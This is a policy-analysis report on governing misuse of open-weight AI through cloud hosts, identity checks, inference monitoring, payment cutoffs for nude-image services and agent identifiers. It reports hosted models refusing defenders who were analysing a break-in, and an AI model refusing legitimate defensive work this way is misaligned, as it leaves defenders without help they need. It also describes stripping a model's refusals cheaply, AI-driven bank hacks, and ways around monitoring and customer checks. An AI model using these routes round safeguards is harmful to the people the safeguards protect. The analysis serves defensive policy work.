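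The largest owners are also easy to identify. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government could keep other buyers from building up comparable computing power, but some of these companies rent out chips by the hour, so a customer can use thousands without buying any.

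## Cloud companies and model hosts as a point of control

Few people own a machine that can run a large open-weight model well, so most users depend on rented servers, model hosts and related services, together called serving infrastructure. A government could require the companies that provide this infrastructure to refuse dangerous customers.

### From the file to the answer

An open-weight model can reach its users through several kinds of company. A file repository such as Hugging Face stores the weights for people to download. A cloud company rents out servers where customers can install the weights. A model service such as Featherless runs the model itself and sells its answers by the token. Resellers buy access from model services and sell it to their own customers.

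| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What a refused user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| File repository | Downloads, and the account if it requires one | New downloads | Use any existing copy |
| Cloud company | Who pays, how many chips, for how long, and network traffic | The rental | Move the weights to another company's server |
| Model service | Every request and answer | One request or a whole account | Switch services, or rent a server |
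| Reseller | Its customer's account, and usually the requests | That customer's access | Find another reseller |

A repository has the least control over a file after people have downloaded it. One example is ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool from China. Its user names a target in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the attack, from scouting the target to stealing its data. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers were misusing it and had completed some intrusions in under three hours. *FBI, AI 해킹도구 ARTEX 악용 경보…저장소 내려도 포크·상용판이 계속 돈다* (송, 2026) reports that modified copies and commercial versions keep running even if the original repository is taken down, and that more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet.

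A model service has the most control because it can read a request to break into a bank and refuse it. The refused customer can then rent a server and run a model on it. Running GLM-5.3 at its published precision takes eight H200 chips, which would cost $24 an hour at $3 per chip. The cloud company would see only that the customer was paying and the chips were in use.

### Checking who rents a server

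Banks have to verify who their customers are, partly to catch money launderers. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar know-your-customer check for companies that rent out computing power. The US government would set a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and providers would keep records on customers above it and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend it later.

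Heim and other colleagues widened the idea in 2024, in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The paper proposed that cloud companies protect models and hardware from theft, keep records, verify what customers report about their work, and enforce the rules by refusing service. Much of the record-keeping would need no new surveillance, since cloud companies already count chips and hours to bill customers.

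The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. American companies that rent out servers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. The rule would have covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably would not have covered a service that runs GLM-5.3 itself and sells only the answers. It also would not have covered customers who had shown that they were American.

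The Biden administration left office without making the rule final. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on training, but the identity checks rested on an order from his first term. American providers still have to turn away anyone on a sanctions list. The proposed Remote Access Security Act deals with foreigners' access to controlled chips and would not require checks on domestic customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the thresholds for computing power in American, European and British policy and found that all of them applied to training and none to inference.

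A threshold designed for training would miss almost anyone running a downloaded model. The revoked order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GLM-5.3 would need about 10²¹ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of that threshold, to write the 13 billion tokens in the earlier example of a search for software flaws. Even if the model also processed 100 tokens of input for every token it wrote, the total would be about a thousandth of the threshold. A rule that caught such a customer would have to cover rentals so small that it would also cover many students and start-ups.

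Identity checks also fail against people who lie. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American closed models, then used those answers to improve their own models. The American companies had strong commercial reasons to stop this and could read the requests. A cloud company renting out a bare server would have less information with which to detect such deception.

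### Which controls are ready

Ansari's survey covers 20 methods of monitoring or controlling inference. It classes 15 of them as deployable, meaning that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all sell access to models running on servers that they or a partner control. The survey treats people who run their own copies of a model as a gap in coverage.

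The last column below applies the same methods to a rented server on which the customer installs the model.

| Method | Ansari's rating | On a server the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each customer's tokens | Deployable | The provider can count chip-hours but not tokens |
| Verifying accounts and tracing requests | Deployable | Accounts only |
| Filtering answers | Deployable | Not possible without access to the customer's data |
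| Limiting how fast a customer can work | Deployable | Possible by limiting the number of chips |
| Restricting the countries served | Deployable | Possible, but a customer can use an intermediary |
| Shutting off a running model | Deployable | Possible by ending the rental |
| Recording which experts a model uses | 2 to 3 years | Not possible without access to the model |
| Proving what runs in a sealed part of the chip | 2 to 3 years | Possible if the customer takes part |
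| Mathematical proof of what a model computed | 5 to 10 years | Possible in principle if the customer takes part |
| Measuring the power each request uses | Speculative | Total power only |

When a customer runs a model on a server it rents, the provider can limit or end the rental, but it can't refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

A method can also be "deployable" but adequate against few adversaries. Ansari rated each method against developers, companies running models, ordinary users and people who modify models, each at three levels of skill, making 12 kinds of adversary. Filtering answers was adequate against only two and inadequate against five. No method was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two, so the ratings are fairly consistent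 but still rest on judgement.

Modifying a model removes its built-in safeguards but not the cloud provider's own controls. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' figures for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest open-weight model. Modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A cloud company therefore can't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests.

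### Recognising a model without reading the customer's data

Suppose a government told cloud companies to keep GLM-5.3 off their servers. A company could check whether the digital fingerprint of any file on a customer's disk matched those of the published weights. But changing even one weight changes a file's fingerprint, so the check would miss modified copies. Quantisation, for example, changes nearly every weight. A customer could also encrypt the disk to hide the files.

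Measuring the chips from outside would disturb the customer less. Each model has its own pattern of power use and memory traffic, but models with the same design have very similar patterns. A provider could hardly tell GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, which has the same design but is much worse at building attacks. People with full access to a product can also miss what is inside it. According to the House committees, Anysphere built a model for its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot, and the public found out only after an independent developer recognised it.

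A provider that knew which model a customer was running would still not know what the customer was doing with it. A bank and a thief may both run the same model on the bank's code to look for flaws. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know who owns the code or read the requests. Hospitals, law firms and banks rent servers on the understanding that nobody at the cloud company reads their files. Ansari notes that monitoring each request intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring each training run, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

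Some chips, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, can now run work in a sealed mode meant to keep the server's owner from reading it. The same technology can produce a signed statement of which program the chip is running, which a customer could use to prove that a server ran only an approved model, without showing the provider any requests. But an attacker would rent from a company that didn't ask for proof.

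Outgoing traffic is a more practical signal. If a rented server tries thousands of passwords on other people's computers, the victims can complain and the cloud company can shut the server down without reading anything on it. This works against noisy attacks, but it doesn't help when an attacker uses the server only to develop an exploit and launches it from somewhere else.

### Licences, liability and bans on Chinese models

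Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for model-hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. This threshold covers the biggest cloud companies, which are best able to check their customers. Smaller hosts and individuals who download the weights need no review. If a large cloud company chooses not to host the model because of the review, its customers can move to a smaller host that may check them less.

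The review could also conflict with American law, because Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the company, including technical information. If the review required a cloud company to send Z.ai details of its own security, the cloud company might first need an export licence. The clause may also have a commercial motive as well as a safety one. The House committees point out that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which lets the developer charge them.

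Beijing may limit the supply of new weights more than any licence does. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. This would slow the growth of the stock of released weights but would not affect those already released, such as GLM-5.3.

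Axios reported in July 2026 that US officials were considering making companies liable for the models they host. The effect would depend on which companies a law covered. A repository could do nothing about copies already downloaded. A model service can see misuse and stop it, so it comes closest to meeting Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper be able to prevent the misconduct reliably. A cloud company that rents out bare servers would have to inspect its customers' work or guess which of them were dangerous.

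Liability can also lead an honest host to stop offering a model. Suppose a host earns $1,000 a year from each customer, and one customer in 10,000 uses the model to cause $20 million of damage. If the host has to pay for that damage, each customer costs it an average of $2,000 a year, so it does better to drop the model unless it can identify the dangerous customer cheaply. That would suit a government that wants nobody to use the model, but a government that wants to stop only attackers would have driven thousands of lawful users to hosts abroad.

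The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 is mostly about other problems. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry covered where Chinese models come from, whether their makers copied American ones, and whether American companies have affordable alternatives. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the main proposals among the report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product. The committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

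These proposals have different aims:

- Support for American open-weight models is mainly trade policy. The committees found that the best American one ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models, and that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository.
- The bar on federal and infrastructure use is national security policy. It protects the government from hidden faults in a Chinese model and from depending on a Chinese supplier.
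- Sharing information about threats, another of the report's headings, comes closest to preventing misuse, since it could help companies defend themselves whichever model an attacker used.

A ban on lawful use would do little about misuse, as the three companies the committees studied show. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' view that this arrangement greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one could take up to six months. If both companies switched to American models, a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3 could still use it.

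Trade and safety goals can also conflict. The committees want an American open-weight model that can replace GLM-5.3 because businesses need an alternative, which is a reasonable aim. But no one could recall that model either, and if it were as good at finding security flaws, it would add to the dangerous models already in circulation.

### Exposed servers, stolen accounts and hosts abroad

A check on cloud customers doesn't cover people who run models on their own machines, and nobody knows how many do. In January 2026, SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, published a partial count. Over 293 days, they found about 175,000 computers in 130 countries on which strangers could use Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. Around 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the computers were set up to let the model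 use software tools as well as write text.

The scan counted only machines that their owners had left open to the internet, usually by changing Ollama's default settings. The true number of self-run models is therefore larger, perhaps much larger.

Exposed machines also give strangers free computing power. If the 23,000 busiest each generated 20 tokens a second, together they would produce about 40 billion tokens a day. However, most ran Llama, Qwen or Gemma models much smaller than GLM-5.3. Together, the machines could write a very large number of scam messages, but they would be a poor substitute for a data centre running GLM-5.3.

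Stolen accounts also defeat an identity check, because the provider has verified a real customer but someone else is using the service. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud account credentials, used them to reach hosted AI models, and appeared to be selling the access. Sysdig calculated that the victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. A spending alert would quickly reveal a theft of that size. But an attacker who needs only $1,000 of computing, as in the Firefox test, could stay well below a large company's usual spending.

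Hosts abroad remain the largest gap. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest American companies had computing power equal to more than 5 million H100s, and running a copy of GLM-5.3 takes only 16. The US government can pressure some of those owners through chip exports and access to American customers, but an attacker needs only one owner who won't cooperate.

### The servers behind the South Korean bank breaches

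The breaches at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 test these ideas, because investigators identified which services the attacker used. The attacks came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. By 6 October, financial authorities had identified 33 internet addresses behind the attacks.

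The security company CrowdStrike traced the activity to two servers. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's main server was in Hong Kong and that the other ran ARTEX, probably against the South Korean institutions. The attacker had left directories open, so CrowdStrike could read records of past sessions. In one session, the attacker asked for help writing a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher.

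ARTEX used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as its main model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a reseller. People can download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and run it themselves, but this attacker apparently found it easier to pay a reseller.

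Several companies could therefore have interrupted the attack. The firms renting out the two servers could have shut them down, the reseller could have refused the requests, and whoever supplied the reseller could have cut it off. None of them is known to have done so in time. The supplier would have had trouble finding the attacker, since a reseller sends many customers' requests through its own account, and cutting off the reseller would have stopped all of those requests.

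It is much less clear whether a refusal would have prevented the breaches. An attacker who could choose among three models and operate two servers could probably have found another reseller or installed DeepSeek on a rented machine, though that would have taken time and more skill. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the attacks that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. A refusal is most likely to stop attackers who lack those skills.

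Much about the case is unconfirmed, including who the attacker was and how much data they took. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Better-organised groups use the same combination of services. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes one that attacked several high-value targets using ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model.

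### When hosted models refuse the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it ran a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A defender who asks what a piece of attack code does sends a model much the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it, so strict filtering tends to block defenders just when they have real attack code to examine. Running the model itself also let Hugging Face keep the evidence private, which matters because records of a break-in can contain passwords and customers' data.

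Hugging Face had the servers and staff to run its own copy of GLM-5.2. A small hospital responding to a break-in probably has neither and would depend on a hosted model. If governments pressed every host to drop GLM-5.2 and its successors, the hospital would lose access, while Hugging Face and a well-equipped attacker could still run their own copies.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this argument into a mathematical model. When a developer withholds an AI system, attackers and defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a foreign model or access through a reseller. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance that one of its members has found one after *t* years is

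1 − e^(−*λt*)

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After a year, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of defenders, so restriction would hold back a larger share of defenders. Other rates can reverse this result. Restriction delays casual attackers most because they have few ways to find a substitute. Commey finds that strict control is the best policy under some assumptions and open release under others.

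The same model can be used to judge a head start for defenders, like the two weeks when only Z.ai's security partners could use GLM-5.3. The head start helps defenders who put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take three months on average to do this, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a two-week head start is long enough for only 14% of defenders, while three months would be enough for 57%.

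Hosts could reduce the harm to defenders by giving verified security teams access to models with looser filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Teams would need to enrol before an attack, because a company can't wait a week for a credential check during a break-in.

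## Hosting and payment controls on AI nude-image services

Companies have withdrawn hosting, card payments and app-store listings from some services that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. Many of these services run on open-weight models that nobody can recall, so the withdrawals are a test of whether cutting off other inputs works.

In 2022, image generators became good enough to make nude images of particular people. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and blocked sexual requests. That August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on web images that included pornography and had a filter that users could easily disable. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people, while modified versions of Stable Diffusion became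 effective tools for making them.

Much of the modification uses adapters, small add-on files that change what a model draws and can make it reproduce one person's face. Model-sharing sites distribute the adapters, and website operators build the modified models into products that need only a photograph and a click.

### What the websites rely on

In July 2025, Indicator released a study of 85 AI nude-image websites. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos describes reviewing each site by hand, inspecting source code and collecting data from outside services. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Wired reported the study's estimates that the sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might be making up to $36 million a year. The revenue estimate is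 less certain because the operators don't publish accounts.

The research company Graphika counted AI nude-image services in 2023. A later count, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), covers 181 sites, of which 104 used Cloudflare and 28 used another hosting company, Vercel. The two companies therefore served about three-quarters of the sites, though the institute doesn't suggest that either knew what these customers were selling.

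| Period | Sites | Traffic | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 | 24 million visitors | Graphika |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors a month | Lakatos |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million visitors a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |

These figures can't show a trend, because each comes from a different list. The longest list includes face-swapping sites and general photo editors that lack safeguards. Both later counts averaged about 220,000 visitors a month per site, so the higher total may reflect only a wider search.

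A better comparison follows the same sites over time. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. Visits to the main address of Clothoff, one of the best known, more than doubled. Bad publicity had not reduced traffic. A broad withdrawal of services had not yet been tried, since five of the ten sites still used Cloudflare and six still offered Google sign-in.

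### Civitai loses its card processor

Payment companies had more effect on Civitai, an American site where people share image models and adapters. In November 2024, it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). A survey in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on the site (15%) were adapters made to imitate real people. Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found users offering payment for them anyway.

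In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual material. It also stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Civitai still lost card payments. Its notice *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that the processor was about to leave, and an update says it left a day early.

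On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person. The company called this a requirement for continuing talks with new payment partners. It also cited the Take It Down Act, signed that week, which makes it a US federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised to copy as many as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Many users and creators moved to another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art. Tensor.Art also restricted sexual and celebrity material in July, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

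An archive of deleted models later became the main source for at least one community. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. The links led to 1,451 sexual models, 98.7% of which were on that archive. Of the models people shared from it, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once.

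Card payments returned to Civitai in October 2025, but only on a separate site without sexual content (Civitai, 2025). The original site continued to allow sexual images. Payment companies had therefore got the likenesses of real people removed from the largest library and made the remaining copies harder for newcomers to find. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that this would hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily", but nobody has measured whether it did.

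### Posting after MrDeepfakes closed

The best before-and-after study measures the sharing of fake images and requests for them. MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake pornography of celebrities, had more than 650,000 users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). It shut down in early May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The site said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service.

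Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for effects on three other forums. For each forum, they estimated how active the fake-image section would have been without the two events. They used a weighted average of activity in the sections for other kinds of pornography, which had closely tracked activity in the fake-image section before the events.

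All three forums were busier than estimated. The 4chan board had about 3,294 extra posts a week, and 86% of a sample of its opening posts were requests for fake sexual images. The fake-image section of a large pornography forum had 737 extra posts and 111 extra new contributors a week. On the third forum, an image-sharing site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, but two related categories showed no clear change.

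Users moving from MrDeepfakes can't easily explain all of this growth. MrDeepfakes had averaged about 134 posts a week, or 48,734 over seven years, and the pornography forum alone gained more than five times that weekly number. Better tools probably contributed. Alibaba released the weights of its video model Wan in early 2025, and Cui and colleagues attribute to it two-thirds of the fake videos on the 4chan board a year later. Better AI would not make the sections for ordinary pornography grow, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of better tools from the effects of the closure and the law. Activity on the pornography forum had also started rising in March, before the closure and the law.

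The study is therefore strong evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce posting on these forums, and weaker evidence that they increased it. It doesn't measure visits to the commercial sites.

### App stores, advertisements and new laws

App stores have made the most visible difference. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress people in photographs. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though many presumably wanted them for other purposes. Both companies removed most of the apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many others in March, but the same searches returned none in June. A curious teenager is now less likely to find such an app by searching for obvious terms, although general face-swapping and photo-editing apps can still be misused.

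Advertising bans have worked badly. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025 and sued the company behind one app, CrushAI, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counts more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms that year. Patane's Graphika report, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes advertisers who replaced explicit wording with hints and used harmless-looking web addresses.

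Removing every advertisement would leave most of the traffic. Display advertising brought 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites on the institute's list, and social media brought 3.6%. Just over half the visits were direct, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. Some direct visitors had probably seen an advertisement earlier, but search engines look like a more useful place to intervene than advertising.

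Lawsuits have closed some sites. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and the total had reached 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Chiu's office said in 2025 that ten sites had gone offline or stopped serving California. Operators often have other sites in reserve. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each appeared to share an operator.

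Governments have begun to ban the tools themselves. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes it a crime to supply them. The European Union added a ban to its AI Act that began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect. The AI Act largely exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban mainly affects suppliers, leaving private users to national criminal law.

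These laws give hosts and payment companies a stronger reason to drop a customer than their own terms of service did, but the laws will still need enforcement. Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, but only two of the 163 nude-image sites that the institute could reach from Britain in April 2026 checked ages.

### Why sellers are easier to stop than private users

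A private user needs to get the model files only once and can then make still images at home on a gaming graphics card, without customers, a public web address or income. A seller has to let strangers find the site, keep it running at an address they can return to, and collect many small payments. Each of these tasks usually involves another company that can refuse, and every interruption costs the seller money.

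Sellers can replace some of the services they lose. The sites pay affiliates up to 40% of the revenue from the customers those affiliates bring in. One site claims to have paid out $2.6 million, which would imply sales of at least $6.5 million, but Patane could not verify the claim. A business that can pay such commissions can also afford an expensive payment service. The institute found that some sites display familiar card logos but pass the payment through a cryptocurrency company. Others accept Telegram's in-app currency, which customers buy through Apple or Google. One site recruited individuals to take payments through their personal accounts.

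Blocking payments also does not directly stop free samples. Sites typically give each new user one to five free images, and one image is enough to humiliate a classmate. A payment block prevents this only if the operator loses enough money to close the site or stop offering samples.

Some private users also make images for other people for free. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the 4chan board in 41 days, and the most active producer made 780 of them. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities. Cutting off card payments would hardly affect this exchange.

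The board, however, produced only about 18,000 items a month. If one in a hundred of the commercial sites' 40 million monthly visitors made a single image, those sites would produce 400,000 a month. Closing most of the commercial sites could therefore prevent a great deal of abuse even if every private user carried on.

Around the start of 2026, people were publicly asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women in photographs. Its maker, xAI, limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards five days later. The institute counted 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March, but only about 15,000 of them in March. The drop is a hint of how casual users respond when an easy route closes, though news coverage had also faded by then and some users may have gone elsewhere. xAI could also change Grok for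 everyone at once, which no company can do with downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

The evidence suggests that committed users moved elsewhere, since they saved the banned models and kept posting. Removing apps and restricting Grok probably deterred some casual users, but no study has followed casual users to see how many stopped.

### Payment companies as censors

Few online businesses can survive without the big payment companies, which are not accountable to voters. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that these companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, and criticises the pressure they put on the game store Itch.io. The ban that Civitai imposed under such pressure covered family-friendly pictures, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones, as well as sexual ones.

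Companies that decide for themselves whom to serve can also spare the wrong businesses. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, says that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in the group's survey reported being banned by the payment company Stripe. He objects that Stripe was meanwhile profiting from AI platforms that exploited those workers' images.

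The reply is that legislators and courts can decide which businesses to cut off. A fake nude of a real person, unlike a lawful adult game, has an identifiable victim who did not consent. A payment company that drops a site because a statute forbids the service is applying a public rule that voters can change and judges can review. The law could also require the company to explain its decision and hear an appeal.

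That answers the objection for sites that openly sell undressing. It is less convincing for a general photo-editing service that some customers misuse, because a payment company that earns little from the service may find it cheaper to close the account than to investigate.

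## Accounts, payments, laboratories and software flaws

A fake-nude website needs an AI model, a web address and a way to take payments. An AI agent that steals money or breaks into a company also needs things that computing power can't supply, such as a bank account, a seller willing to ship to it, or a flaw in somebody's software. The people who control these things usually have no connection to whoever made or runs the model. They can refuse an agent even when it runs on a home computer, where no cloud company can see it.

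### Giving agents an identity

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers. An identifier might show only that an AI agent had sent a request, or it might identify a particular agent and list its user, developer and the tools it can access. The company running the agent would attach the identifier. If victims reported a scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transaction to find the agent and ask that company to shut it down.

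Someone who runs a downloaded model has no such company in between, so they can leave the identifier off. For privately run agents, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on cloud companies, which can notice very large deployments, and on the services that agents use. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a company it trusts, even if the bank did not know where the model was running.

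If many services did this, people would come under pressure to use agents from approved companies. Those agents might log everything their users did or work badly in their users' language. Chan and colleagues suggest making certification free and automatic, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt did for website security certificates. They also suggest limiting the requirement to riskier services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

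Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose ways to link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for a court case, as internet providers do with their customers' details. Services could also build a separate entrance for agents, with higher speed limits to attract them, and close it in an emergency without shutting out human users. A separate entrance was attractive in early 2025 because agents still struggled with websites designed for people, but the researchers warned that this advantage might not last.

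Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

### Signed requests

The most widely adopted standard for identifying agents on the web is Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. An agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the public key's address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Rijo explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) that older methods identified visiting software by the name it gave itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which cloud customers share.

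The signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the key. The draft standard, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), states that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Signing is optional. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this because it is for "honest clients that want to be recognised". A stolen key also can't be cancelled everywhere at once. The operator can remove it from the published list, but each website keeps accepting the key until the site next refreshes its copy of the list.

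*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on 30 prominent agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests at the end of 2025. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or websites by default that they were dealing with an AI.

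More companies have adopted signing since then. Amazon's agent service signs its browser traffic, and Google signs some of its agent's requests but still tells websites to rely mainly on address checks. Meta began signing around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company DataDome who was still seeing relatively few signed requests from Meta at the end of that month. The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a website-testing company, calls the standard "still niche on the open web". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the draft as a working document only on 1 September 2026.

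When many people share an agent, its signature identifies the company behind it but not the customer giving the orders. A code called a Hashed User ID partly addresses this by letting a website act against a single account behind a shared agent, as Rijo reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that tie an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. The standards bodies have not settled how far identification should go. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that the subject kept coming up at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, and asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for.

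### When an agent looks like a customer

None of this stops an agent that presents itself as a person. It can use an ordinary browser on a home connection and log in with a real customer's password. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns public services and businesses that they may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) likewise notes that a login shows control of the account, but that a program can use valid credentials too.

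A website can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because people don't sign their requests. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders a day: 940 from people, 50 from agents that sign, and 10 from agents posing as people. If it refuses every unsigned order, it blocks the 940 orders from people along with the 10 from disguised agents.

The shop could instead ask every customer to prove they are human. Picture puzzles and similar tests are unreliable, and become less reliable as models improve. Identity documents are stronger evidence, but agents can use forged or stolen ones, and honest customers have to give up some privacy. In 2024, Chan and colleagues raised the possibility of letting people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. Even a perfect proof wouldn't stop someone from passing the check and then handing the account to an agent.

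Identity checks work best against schemes that need many accounts. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. If each account had required a different real person, the fraud would have been much harder. But a thief with one stolen bank login needs no new account, and an attacker who exploits a software flaw may not need an account at all.

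### A copy that pays its own way

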